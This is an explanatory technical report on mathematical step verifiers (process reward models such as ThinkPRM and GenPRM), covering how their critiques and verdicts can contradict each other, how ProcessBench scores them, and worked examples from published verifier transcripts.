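# When a step verifier's verdict contradicts its own critique

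## What is a step verifier, and when does its verdict contradict its critique?

Language models usually solve a mathematics problem in written steps that end with the answer. Comparing that answer with an answer key is easy but doesn't check the steps, and a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics check solutions written by open language models. Among the solutions with a right final answer, the experts found a flawed step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset) and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems (the Omni-MATH dataset).

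A step verifier is a model that judges each step of a solution. It is also called a process reward model (PRM) because it looks at the working as well as the answer, and its judgments can serve as rewards when developers train another model.

Many step verifiers are classifiers. A classifier takes the problem and the solution so far and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step, higher if the step looks correct, without giving a reason. A generative step verifier writes its judgment as text. The simplest kind writes only "yes" or "no" after each step. This report is about the kind that first writes a critique, which examines the step and states whether it has a flaw, and then a step label, which is the verdict on that step. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such verifier, ThinkPRM, and *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025)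 introduces another. The next section describes their formats. Everything a verifier writes about one solution, both critiques and verdicts, is its verification chain.

Whether the critique improves the verdict depends on the set-up. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier to answer only yes or no, and it scored 60.0 on ProcessBench, a benchmark described below. With the same training data plus written reasoning and small programs that check the step, the score was 75.2. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found the reverse on the same benchmark: their best verifier scored 67.5 when it gave only labels and 65.7 when it explained each one first. Both outcomes are possible because a generative verifier predicts its verdict word from the problem, the step and the critique together, and nothing in the architecture makes the verdict follow from the critique.

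### What verifiers are for

The oldest use of a verifier is choosing among finished solutions. A model writes N solutions to a problem and the verifier scores each one. The program then either keeps the highest-scoring solution (best-of-N selection) or adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. A verifier can also score unfinished solutions. In guided beam search, the program holds several partial solutions, samples possible next steps for each, and continues only from those that score well. Khalifa and colleagues sampled four next steps per partial solution and ran the search for up to twenty steps.

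A third use is training. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model whenever its solution had a valid format and the verifier's final verdict on it was favourable. The model then averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the rewards came from an answer key and 44.1% when they came from a version of the verifier that gave labels without explanations.

Finally, the critique can go back to the solver as feedback. When Zhao and colleagues did this with Gemma-3-12b-it, an open model from Google, its average score on four benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 55.4% after three rounds of revision. When it used its own critiques instead, its average reached only 50.8%.

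Selection, search and training use the verifier's verdict or a number that represents it, while revision uses the critique. When the two disagree, revision acts on one judgment of the step and the other uses act on the opposite one. A program that selects solutions also discards the critique, which would have exposed the disagreement.

### The two kinds of contradiction

Suppose a solution contains the step "17 × 6 = 112". The true product is 102. A verifier's critique can state a flaw or find none, and its verdict can accept the step or reject it, which gives four combinations (the critiques are invented):

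| | Verdict accepts the step | Verdict rejects the step |
|---|---|---|
| **Critique states a flaw:** "17 × 6 is 102, so 112 is wrong." | Accepting contradiction | Agreement, both right |
| **Critique finds no flaw:** "60 + 52 = 112, so the product is right." | Agreement, both wrong | Rejecting contradiction |

In an accepting contradiction, the verifier's critique identifies an error in a step, but its verdict accepts the step. In a rejecting contradiction, the verdict rejects a step even though the critique identifies no error.

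The table also shows that whether a verdict contradicts its critique is separate from whether the verdict is correct. In the bottom-left cell, the critique gets 7 × 6 wrong and the verdict repeats the error, so both are wrong but they don't contradict each other. In the bottom-right cell, the verdict contradicts the critique but is right, so a test that looked only at verdicts would count it as a success. If the step had read "17 × 6 = 102", the right judgments would become wrong and the wrong ones right, but the same two cells would still contain contradictions. Because a step either has a flaw or doesn't, a contradiction guarantees that either the critique or the verdict is wrong about it, but doesn't show which.

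A critique can also be wrong and still agree with its verdict. For example, a verifier that writes "17 × 6 is 108, so 112 is wrong" and rejects the step has reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. There is good evidence that this happens often, although it comes from verifiers of whole proofs, not steps. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 proofs written by language models. They graded each verifier in two ways, on its valid-or-invalid verdict alone and on whether its explanation and the location it gave for the error also matched the experts'. Under the stricter grading, average accuracy on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points, and the accuracy of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. The drop does not measure how often verdicts contradict critiques, because it includes rejections based on imaginary flaws,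 where the two agree. The figures do not separate these from rejections with an incomplete explanation or none that supports them.

Some related terms sound like contradiction but mean something else. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection" for verdicts that are wrong about the step, whereas an accepting or rejecting contradiction is a verdict that conflicts with the critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies "outcome-process inconsistency" by grading the verdict and critique separately, each against its own reference. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) is closest to the present subject because it argues for training judges whose reasons necessitate their final label.

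A critique may raise a doubt and later withdraw it, so only its final conclusion counts. If it names a flaw but calls it harmless, whether acceptance contradicts the critique depends on the standard that the verifier is supposed to apply. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. The experts in the proof study distinguished fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as slips of notation, so under their scheme a verifier can consistently note a slip and still accept the proof. If no verdict can be extracted, because the text breaks off or ignores the required format, the output is an invalid judgment rather than a contradiction.

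### Where a mismatch can arise

So far there has been one critique and one verdict, but real chains have more parts. Rahman and colleagues trained verifiers that write an explanation and a label for every step, then a separate yes or no on the whole solution, called the solution verdict. Many systems also compute a score from the probability of a verdict word such as "yes". These parts can disagree in three places.

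Between a critique and its step label, the disagreement is the one in the table, and it is the main subject of what follows.

A verifier's solution verdict can fail to match its step labels, as when it labels step 3 "incorrect" but declares the solution correct. This is a contradiction if the verdict is about whether the reasoning is sound throughout. It need not be one if the verdict is only about the final answer, since flawed solutions can reach right answers, as some in ProcessBench do. Some developers state in the prompt how step errors affect the verdict. The prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) tells the verifier to output "false" if any step contained errors or if it notices new inconsistencies at the last stage, so the verifier can approve every step and still output "false" without contradicting itself. Rahman and colleagues rely on a looser link. They train on the solution verdict because,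 in their view, it implicitly sums up the labels written before it, but the same model generates the verdict as more text, with no calculation over the labels to ensure that it matches them.

The written verdict and the score may disagree for reasons unrelated to the critique. A program turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, while Zheng and colleagues, for two classifiers, used whichever threshold gave the best result on the grade-school problems. If a generative verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and writes it after a critique that finds no error, a program with a threshold of 0.7 records a rejection. If the threshold is 0.5 and the program samples words at random in proportion to their probabilities, the same verifier will write "no"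 four times in ten, while its score of 0.6 still counts as an acceptance.

Comparing the critique with the step label, and the step label with the solution verdict, helps locate a contradiction. For example, a critique may find an error in step 3 while the label passes that step and the solution verdict is "no". Someone who compares only the critique with the solution verdict would miss the wrong label, and a search program that uses step labels would continue from the faulty step.

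### ProcessBench and what it leaves out

ProcessBench is the usual benchmark for step verifiers. Zheng and colleagues took problems from four public datasets, from grade school to olympiad level, and collected solutions from twelve open models. Three experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, and up to two more joined when they disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed, which left 3,400. The experts marked only the first error because it is debatable whether the steps after it count as correct. For example, a step that correctly doubles a wrong number is valid algebra on a false premise.

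The verifier's task is to return one index. Steps count from 0, and −1 means that the solution has no error. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier returns exactly the marked step, and *b* the share of flawless solutions for which it returns −1. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so a verifier cannot do well by approving everything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model prompted to act as a critic, approved every flawless grade-school solution (*b* = 100%) but located only 15.5% of the errors. The ordinary average of those two numbers is 57.8, while the F1 is 26.8. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, got 61.4% and 54.6% on the OlympiadBench problems. Because these numbers are similar, its F1 of 57.8 is almost the same as their ordinary average.

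For models that write critiques, the prompt asks for the index as a boxed final answer, and the scoring uses that index alone. The critique has no effect on the result. Suppose the first error is in step 2, and four verifiers write the following:

| Critique | Boxed index | Score on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the error in step 2 | 2 | Right |
| Finds no error anywhere | 2 | Right |
| Finds the error in step 2 | −1 | Wrong |
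| Finds no error anywhere | −1 | Wrong |

The second row is a rejecting contradiction, which F1 counts as a success. The third is an accepting contradiction, which F1 scores the same as the ordinary oversight in the fourth. F1 therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the contradiction rate. A verifier with a perfect score could write critiques that find no error in any step, and one with a very low score could be entirely consistent. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting step-level F1 or a similar error-detection score alongside final-answer accuracy, but F1 still measures only where the verifier places the error. The proof benchmark does grade explanations, but it compares them with what experts wrote, not with the verifier's verdict.

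The ProcessBench F1 scores that Khalifa and colleagues report for ThinkPRM appear to be based on a single yes-or-no verdict for each whole solution, since that is the output their evaluation prompt specifies. If so, the scores don't depend on whether the verifier identifies the right step. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scores 87.3 on the OlympiadBench problems and the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scores 72.2, but GenPRM had to name the first wrong step, so the 15-point gap does not show that ThinkPRM is the better verifier.

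## How do ThinkPRM and GenPRM get from a critique to a verdict?

ThinkPRM reviews the whole solution in one chain of thought, then answers a single question about it, and that answer provides the score that other programs use. GenPRM reviews the solution one paragraph at a time and gives each paragraph its own score.

### ThinkPRM: one chain, then one question

Khalifa and colleagues made ThinkPRM by fine-tuning open reasoning models, language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Most of their experiments use the versions with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. The verifier receives a problem and a complete or partial solution, then writes up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words).

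ThinkPRM labels each step "correct" or "incorrect" in a box within its running text rather than in a separate field. In Khalifa and colleagues' published example, it checks a calculation of the surface area of a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a small cube cut from one corner. It recomputes the first area and labels that step immediately. On the second step, it describes the cut and tries another approach before writing the label. After the fourth and last label, it writes out one more doubt and resolves it.

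When the chain ends, the program adds the fixed question "Is the solution correct?" and looks at the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word. The training example in the paper ends with the same question and its answer, so fine-tuning has prepared the model for it. The score is:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The division leaves all other words out of account. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. The formula can also be written in terms of the raw values that a language model assigns to words before it converts them into probabilities. If *d* is the raw value of "yes" minus that of "no", then

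score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a difference of 3 gives 0.95 and a difference of 6 gives 0.998. Moderate differences therefore push the score close to 0 or 1. Khalifa and colleagues find that scores cluster there, so in practice the score is often little more than a yes or a no.

This score is a second judgment, not one calculated from the step labels. The labels can influence it because they are in the model's context when it answers the question. But a chain that labels step 3 "incorrect" can still end with a score of 0.9, and a chain that approves every step can end with 0.1. The program could instead have derived the score from the labels, for example by rejecting any solution with a step labeled "incorrect". Compared with that rule, asking a separate question has the practical advantages of giving a graded score and working even if a label is missing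 or malformed.

### What the ThinkPRM score is used for

Khalifa and colleagues usually choose among finished solutions by adding up the scores for each final answer and picking the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, while one gives 15 and scores 0.95. The totals are 1.2 and 0.95, so they would pick 12. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, they instead took the solution with the highest score, because this worked better with every verifier they tried. In the example, that solution's answer is 15.

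In guided beam search, the program prompts the verifier with the same question about each partial solution. The score is meant to judge candidate next steps, but it covers everything written so far, so an error in step 1 can lower the score of a sound step 5. At the end, the program takes the most common final answer among the remaining solutions.

A verifier can use more computation to reach a verdict in two ways. In parallel scaling, it writes K separate chains about the same solution and the program averages their scores. With four chains instead of one, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM raised the accuracy of beam search by more than 5 percentage points on problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter version did about as well with four chains as with eight. In sequential scaling, the program adds a phrase such as "Let me double check" and the verifier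 continues its chain, for up to four rounds. One chain can then contain two different labels for the same step, and the model computes its score from a chain that includes both. With the same number of tokens, the two methods performed about equally, though parallel scaling did slightly better in some tests.

None of these procedures uses the step labels. Khalifa and colleagues use the labels to filter the training data, and a person can read them to see why a solution scored badly. If ThinkPRM describes an error in step 3 but labels the step correct, the contradiction affects which solution the program selects only if it changes ThinkPRM's answer to the final question.

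### GenPRM: a verdict for every paragraph

Zhao and colleagues give GenPRM the solution one paragraph at a time, each as a new message in a conversation, and the verifier replies before it receives the next one. When it judges paragraph 2, its input contains the problem, paragraphs 1 and 2, and its own earlier critique, but not paragraph 3.

A reply has up to three blocks, always in the same order:

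1. The analysis block examines the paragraph in ordinary language.
2. The verification block, which is optional, contains a short Python program that checks the paragraph. The system runs the program and inserts what it prints, and the model then comments on the result or writes another program.
3. The output block contains the word "Judgement" and a boxed "Yes" or "No".

The critique can therefore span two blocks, and the second can overturn the first. In one published example, a solution replaces cos 86° with sin 2°, and the analysis block approves the replacement. The program then prints that the two values are unequal, and the model eventually works out that the correct replacement is sin 4°. The label is "No", which matches the critique's final conclusion but not its initial approval.

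GenPRM's number for a step, which Zhao and colleagues call the reward, is the probability of the word "Yes" at the point of the verdict. Let sₜ be the problem and the steps before step *t*, aₜ the step itself, and v₁ to vₜ the critiques written so far, including the one for this step. Without programs, the reward is:

rₜ = P(Yes | sₜ, aₜ, v₁, …, vₜ)

With programs, the outputs f₁ to fₜ join the text on which the prediction depends:

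rₜ = P(Yes | sₜ, aₜ, v₁, …, vₜ, f₁, …, fₜ)

The bar means "given". The verifier samples its critique at random, so a second run can produce a different critique and a different reward. The formula also includes earlier critiques, so a mistake in the critique of step 1 can affect the reward for step 4.

Unlike ThinkPRM's score, GenPRM's reward comes from the same position in the output as the step label, since it is the probability that the label is "Yes". GenPRM also doesn't divide this probability by P(yes) + P(no), as ThinkPRM does. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "No" has 0.35, GenPRM's reward is 0.45, whereas ThinkPRM's formula would give 0.56, which puts the step on the other side of 0.5. Such cases should be rare, because few words besides "Yes" and "No" are plausible after an opening box.

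To judge a step more reliably, GenPRM can write N chains and average the rewards:

rₜ = (rₜ of chain 1 + … + rₜ of chain N) / N

To make a yes-or-no decision, a program accepts the step if the average reward reaches 0.5. Zhao and colleagues call this majority voting, but an average and a vote can disagree. Suppose three chains give a step rewards of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The average is 0.57, so the program accepts the step, although "No" is probably more likely than "Yes" in two of the three chains. The averaged decision also has no critique of its own. In this example, two critiques may have identified a flaw in the accepted step, while each critique agrees with the label from its own chain. A check for contradictions therefore has to compare each critique with the label from the same chain.

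Choosing among finished solutions requires one score per solution. Zhao and colleagues describe three ways to get it from the step rewards: take the last step's reward, the mean, or the lowest. For a solution with rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, these give 0.8, 0.63 and 0.2. Only the lowest reward guarantees that a solution with a rejected step scores below 0.5. All three scores are calculated from the step verdicts, but ThinkPRM's solution score is not.

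### What each use takes from the chain

The table sets out which part of the verifier's output each use depends on.

| Use | ThinkPRM | GenPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among finished solutions | Solution score, summed over solutions with the same answer or used alone | Step rewards, reduced to one number |
| Guided beam search | Solution score of each partial solution | Not tested |
| Combining several chains | Mean of the solution scores | Mean of the rewards for each step |
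| Feedback for revision | Not tested | Analysis block of each rejected step |
| ProcessBench | Apparently a yes or no on the whole solution | First rejected step |

During revision, the solver receives only the text of the critique's analysis block, and only for steps with a negative verdict. Zhao and colleagues attribute this verdict to "the policy model", their term for the solver, but they presumably mean the verifier, which judges the steps.

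Under this rule, the solver receives the analysis of a step as feedback only if the verdict rejects the step. If the analysis finds an error but the verdict accepts the step, the solver never receives the analysis. When the verdict rejects a step in which the analysis found nothing wrong, the solver receives feedback that approves the step. This can happen even when the verdict agrees with the critique. In the cosine example, the critique as a whole supports the "No", but the correction is in the verification block, so the solver would receive only the analysis, which approved sin 2°.

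Revision with GenPRM's feedback still helped. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, averaged 42.4% on four mathematics benchmarks before revision and 47.5% after three rounds with that feedback. When it used its own critiques instead, its average fell to 41.4%. These averages don't show how often the solver received an analysis that approved a rejected step.

### GenPRM's results

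The headline figures are from 2025. Writing eight chains instead of one raised GenPRM's average F1 on ProcessBench by 5 to 6 points at every size:

| GenPRM size | F1 with one chain | F1 with eight chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| 7 billion | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| 32 billion | 77.6 | 82.6 |

Writing a critique mostly helps a verifier find errors. On the OlympiadBench problems, the 7-billion-parameter verifier that answers only "Yes" or "No" located 44.8% of the errors and passed 69.6% of the flawless solutions. GenPRM with one chain located 68.3% and passed 76.6%. With eight chains, it located 74.0% and passed 83.5%.

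Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the reply to see which ones mattered. With eight chains, the analysis block alone gave an F1 of 79.3. Adding a program without running it gave 79.9, and running it gave 80.5. When the verifier wrote and ran programs but skipped the analysis, its F1 was only 66.5. So the verdict depends heavily on the analysis, as we'd expect if the verifier uses its critique to decide. But an average can't show that the verdict follows the critique on every step.

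Extra chains use many more tokens. GenPRM writes about 2,800 tokens to check one solution to a MATH problem and about 4,900 for one from Minerva Math, a set of harder problems, so eight chains would need roughly 22,000 and 39,000. In the version of the paper published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Zhao and colleagues use a set of competition problems to test when the extra tokens are worthwhile. With a small token budget, it was better to have the solver write more solutions and take the most common answer, but with a large budget it was better to give the verifier more tokens.

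The AAAI version keeps the reward formulas, the 0.5 threshold, the revision rule and the F1 scores. It adds a comparison with QwQ-32B, the reasoning model that wrote the critiques in GenPRM's training data. QwQ-32B scored 83.7 on ProcessBench, slightly more than the largest GenPRM did with eight chains. Fine-tuning brought a 7-billion-parameter model to within about three points of the much larger QwQ-32B.

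### ThinkPRM's results, and why the F1 scores don't compare

ThinkPRM's F1 scores on ProcessBench seem to be based on one yes-or-no verdict per solution. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 87.3 on OlympiadBench and 85.7 on Omni-MATH. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 72.8 and 67.8 when prompted to verify.

In an appendix, Khalifa and colleagues compare three prompts for the model without fine-tuning. The first asks for a yes or no on the whole solution, the second also asks for the position of the first wrong step, and the third asks for a label on every step. The results for the first prompt are 72.8 and 67.8, the same as in the main comparison, so the main comparison evidently uses a yes or no on the whole solution.

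Their random baselines, 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH, point the same way. Under the official scoring of Zheng and colleagues, a verifier has to name the exact step. Suppose that a random guesser declares a solution flawless with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of its *n* steps at random. It passes a share *q* of the flawless solutions and finds a share (1 − *q*)/*n* of the errors. With the best choice of *q*, its F1 is

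2 / (1 + √*n*)²

This is 15.0 for seven-step solutions and only 26.8 even for three-step solutions, so guessing could hardly reach 39.1 if it had to find the right step.

Khalifa and colleagues don't state the exact formula for F1. If it were the harmonic mean of the share of flawless solutions passed and the share of flawed ones rejected, tossing a coin for each solution would score 50, not the reported baselines of 39.1 or 32.7. Those baselines would make sense if they used the more common definition of F1, which combines precision (the share of solutions placed in a class that belong there) and recall (the share of solutions belonging in the class that the verifier found). Under this definition, a coin toss scores below 50 if the class is a minority of the solutions.

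The difference in scoring affects comparisons even for a single model. QwQ-32B-Preview gets an F1 of 57.8 on OlympiadBench under Zheng and colleagues' scoring, while Khalifa and colleagues report 50.6 for the same model on the same problems. The prompts also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to scoring alone.

Tests in which ThinkPRM helped a solver give better evidence of its usefulness. Khalifa and colleagues compared it with a classifier built from the same base model. They trained the classifier on about 712,000 step labels and ThinkPRM on only about 8,000. In beam search on 100 MATH problems, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher with the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM than with the classifier. When the verifiers chose among finished solutions, ThinkPRM's lead was 8 points on graduate-level physics questions and 4.5 on programming problems, although its training data covered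 only mathematics. These tests measured only whether the final answers were correct, so they don't show how accurate the step labels are. Neither the ThinkPRM group nor the GenPRM group tested the other's verifier.

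## What do contradictions look like in published transcripts, and which are only apparent?

Few papers print a verifier's full output, and the examples they print usually illustrate something else, such as a model stuck in a loop or the benefit of running code. Such examples can't show how common contradictions are, but they show why it can be hard to tell whether a verdict contradicts its critique. Neither Khalifa and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues print a clear contradiction between a critique and a step label. The closest case is a critique full of doubts that ends in "yes".

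### Doubts that end in "yes"

Khalifa and colleagues present this chain as an example of incorrect verification. The verifier is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the reasoning model they fine-tuned to make the larger ThinkPRM, used here without that fine-tuning. Their prompt asked for a critique of every step but only one verdict, a yes or no on the whole solution. The chain therefore has no step labels, and any contradiction would be between the critiques and that verdict.

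The problem is about a triangle and one of its excircles, a circle outside the triangle that touches one side and the extensions of the other two. The solution concludes that two angles in the figure are 45°. The model accepts steps 0 and 1, notes a possible "misstatement" in step 2, calls the argument in step 3 "a bit hand-wavy" and questions whether step 4 establishes the 45°. It then writes that the solution might have gaps but "arrives at the correct answer", and concludes "yes, but with some reservations".

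The model's critique contains no claim that a step is wrong, only that some steps might be. The prompt also didn't specify whether "correct" referred to the final answer or to the reasoning throughout. The model's closing remark supports "yes" on the first reading and points towards "no" on the second. This is a hedged critique with no clear conclusion, and calling it an accepting contradiction would mean choosing a standard that the prompt left open. Counts of contradictions need a separate category for such cases.

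The paper also makes it hard to tell whether "yes" was the right verdict. The caption links the chain to a problem about two adjacent squares, but the critique is about a triangle problem that doesn't appear in the paper. The critique does include the construction, which is enough to test the 45° result. The calculation below is not in the paper.

According to the model's summary, J is the center of the excircle opposite corner A. The excircle touches side BC at A₁ and the extensions of AC and AB at B₁ and C₁. The line A₁B₁ is perpendicular to AB and meets it at D, and E is the foot of the perpendicular from C₁ to the line DJ. The solution claims that the angles BEA₁ and AEB₁ are 45°. One triangle that fits this description has the following coordinates:

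- D = (0, 0), with AB along the horizontal axis
- J = (3, 5), with an excircle of radius 5, so C₁ = (3, 0), A₁ = (0, 1) and B₁ = (0, 9)
- A = (−12, 0), B = (4/3, 0) and C = (−16/3, 5)
- E = (27/34, 45/34)

The direction from E to B is proportional to (55, −135), and from E to A₁ to (−81, −33). Their dot product is 55 × (−81) + (−135) × (−33) = 0, so the angle BEA₁ is 90°. The same calculation gives 90° for AEB₁. This counterexample refutes the claim of 45°, so if the model summarized the problem and the solution accurately, its "yes" was wrong. The doubt it expressed about step 4 was justified, but it had no basis for writing that the answer was correct, because it never worked the answer out.

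### A definite finding that ends in "no"

In another chain that Khalifa and colleagues print, QwQ-32B-Preview reaches a verdict that plainly follows from its critique. The problem describes a quadrilateral ABCD in which the angles at B and D sum to 270°. The circle through A, B and D meets side CD again at E, with BC = 4, CE = 5 and DE = 7. The task is to find the circle's diameter.

In step 2, the solution takes the length of CD to be 4 + 5 = 9. The model's critique is that E lies on CD, so the length is 5 + 7 = 12. It labels the 9 an error that affects the later steps, and it ends with a boxed "no".

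The same chain also contains a hedge about step 1, where the solution treats the angle sum of 270° as a mistake in the problem and assumes instead that one angle is 90°. The model labels this "a bit problematic" but attributes it to a possible error in the problem statement. The problem is correct. The four angles of a quadrilateral add up to 360°, which leaves 90° for A and C, and the diameter is √130, or about 11.4. The first error is therefore in step 1.

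The model gave only one verdict, and the error in step 2 was enough to justify "no", so its indecision about step 1 did no harm. If it had also needed to label each step, it would have had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" for a step it had called "a bit problematic". If it had chosen "correct", a reader could not have been sure whether that label contradicted the critique.

### When the verifier revises its critique

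A verifier can reject a step that it approved a few lines earlier, and how this looks depends on how much of the chain one reads. GenPRM's example with cos 86° is the clearest. The problem is to simplify cos 54° cos 4° − cos 36° cos 86°. The solution's first paragraph uses the identity cos(90° − *x*) = sin *x* to replace cos 86° with sin 2°. GenPRM then responds as follows:

1. In the analysis block, it claims that 86° is 90° − 2° and concludes that the paragraph is accurate.
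2. It writes a program that compares cos 86° with sin 2° by exact algebra. The program prints "False".
3. It supposes that the two are nevertheless equal as decimals and writes a second program to compare them that way. This one also prints "False".
4. It suspects a rounding error, then writes out the values, 0.0698 and 0.0349. It decides that the paragraph is wrong but blames the identity, which is sound.
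5. It repeats that sin 2° ought to be correct and wonders whether the numerical check is at fault.
6. It finally subtracts 86 from 90, gets 4, and concludes that the replacement should have been sin 4°.
7. It labels the paragraph "No".

The label is right. With sin 4° in place of sin 2°, the expression simplifies to sin 32°.

The whole chain contains no contradiction, because it ends with the correct reason and a label that matches. A reader who saw only the analysis block, which is all the solver receives during revision, would find an approval followed by "No" and count a rejecting contradiction. After the fourth stage, the chain has reached a rejection that matches the label, but for a false reason.

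GenPRM probably learned reversals like this one from its training data. QwQ-32B wrote the critiques in that data, and Zhao and colleagues observed that when a program's output conflicted with the written analysis, the model kept reconsidering until the two agreed. It added the new reasoning after the original analysis, so the mistake presumably stayed in the example.

Running a program can also make a critique worse. An exact-algebra program sometimes fails to recognize that two expressions are equal. If GenPRM relied on that result, it could overturn a correct analysis and give a wrong label that agrees with its final conclusion.

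In a second example from Zhao and colleagues, GenPRM revises its view without running a program. The problem asks for the distance between the foci of the ellipse *x*² + 4*y*² = 9. The solution needs √(9 − 9/4), which is √(27/4), but it writes √(27/4 − 9/4), in effect subtracting 9/4 twice. GenPRM first approves the formula, then finds the wrong number when it recalculates, raises the possibility that the mistake is its own, checks again and labels the paragraph "No". The solution's formula gives a distance of 3√2, or about 4.24, but the correct distance is 3√3, or about 5.20. The whole revision takes place inside the analysis block, so the block on its own agrees with the label.

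Writing order can matter for ThinkPRM too. In the surface-area example, its chain contains one more doubt after the last step label, followed by a dismissal of that doubt. If the chain had instead confirmed the doubt, the label "correct" would have stayed in place with a rejection after it. That would be a real accepting contradiction unless the verifier then wrote a new label.

Some chains never reach a conclusion. Khalifa and colleagues show DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, again without fine-tuning, checking a solution about the value of this continued fraction:

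*x* = 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + …))))

The model correctly finds an extra term in step 6 and says that the solution is flawed from there on. Instead of giving a verdict, it then estimates the fraction numerically and gets 2.414, which conflicts with the 1.414 it had obtained by algebra. The algebra was right, since *x* = √2. The 2.414 is the value of the inner fraction, 1 + 2/*x*, which the model had earlier named *y*. The model doesn't notice this and keeps trying to reconcile the two numbers, and the printed text ends without a yes or no. The output is an invalid judgment rather than a contradiction, because it contains no verdict that could conflict with the critique.

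### When the solution corrects itself

The solver can also revise its work, and a verifier's prompt may account for this. *OPV* (2025) introduces a verifier for long solutions, and its prompt asks for the same kind of index as ProcessBench. The prompt also tells the verifier to treat a step as correct if the solution later revises it accurately, and to count only the last revision if there are several.

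Suppose a solver is solving √(*x* + 6) = *x*. Squaring both sides gives *x*² − *x* − 6 = 0, and in step 2 the solver states that the solutions are 3 and −2. In step 4, the solver substitutes both values into the original equation and discards −2, because √4 is 2, not −2. Under the *OPV* rule, a verifier can write that step 2 includes a false solution and still return −1. This looks like an accepting contradiction to a reader who doesn't know the rule, especially if the critique of step 2 doesn't mention step 4.

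GenPRM can't apply such a rule in the same way because it labels each paragraph before receiving the next one. It would have to judge step 2 as it stands, so "No" would be a reasonable label even though the solver later repairs the mistake.

### Errors carried forward

ProcessBench marks only the first error in a solution, but a verifier that labels every step also has to judge the steps that depend on that error. Suppose step 1 is "17 × 6 = 112", which is wrong, and step 2 is "112 × 2 = 224". A critique might contain no objection to the second calculation while the label says "incorrect". Rules for labeling such steps differ, and whether this is a contradiction depends on which rule the verifier is meant to follow.

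Under the annotation guidelines of *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for step-by-step checking of difficult mathematics, annotators mark a step as incorrect if it relies on an incorrect step. In one example, a proof needs to establish a claim for all positive numbers but covers only the positive integers. Annotators mark the conclusion of that case as incorrect, along with every later step that relies on it.

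Other developers avoid the question by having the verifier stop after the first incorrect step. Khalifa and colleagues put this instruction in the prompt they used to generate ThinkPRM's training chains. Zhao and colleagues tested other models as judges with a similar prompt, which included the explanation that later paragraphs may depend on the error.

Zhao and colleagues used a stricter convention when they estimated labels for GenPRM's training data. For each step, they had a model write many continuations and measured how many reached the right answer. If none did, they treated the step as the first error and set the estimates for all later steps to zero. Presumably this made every later step "incorrect", whether or not it depended on the error.

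The table applies these conventions to the invented solution above, with a third step, "9 + 5 = 14", that uses neither earlier result.

| Convention | Step 1: 17 × 6 = 112 | Step 2: 112 × 2 = 224 | Step 3: 9 + 5 = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each step in itself | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| Also reject dependent steps | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| Reject everything after the first error | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
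| Stop at the first error | Incorrect | No label | No label |

If the critique of step 2 reads "the multiplication is right, but 112 is wrong", it is consistent with the label "incorrect" under the second convention. If it reads only "the multiplication is right", the label may still follow the convention, but the critique omits the reason. A reader would need to look back at the critique of step 1 to see that the contradiction is only apparent.

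QwQ-32B-Preview's critique of the quadrilateral solution identifies the error in step 2 and notes that later steps may rest on it, yet describes the solver's closing admission of difficulty as "a fair assessment". Under the first convention, that comment would support the label "correct" for the last step. Under the second, the label would depend on whether an admission of failure relies on the earlier error.

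### Step label interference

Khalifa and colleagues describe a tendency that is easy to confuse with carrying an error forward. They noticed that a verifier's mistakes on early steps can affect its verdicts on later ones. For example, once it has judged one step incorrect, it becomes more likely to label the following steps incorrect too. They call this step label interference and attribute it to language models generating each word based on the text so far, which can lead a model to commit to a judgment too early. They don't report how often it happens.

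A run of "incorrect" labels can result from the verifier's convention, so it doesn't by itself show interference. In the table, a verifier that follows the second convention should reject step 2, and one that follows the third should reject all three steps. Interference would be easiest to recognize if a verifier meant to follow the first or second convention rejected step 3, which doesn't depend on the error. Even so, step 3 could be wrong for another reason. A stronger test would be to keep the solution the same, change only the verifier's earlier label from "correct" to "incorrect", and see whether its later labels change.

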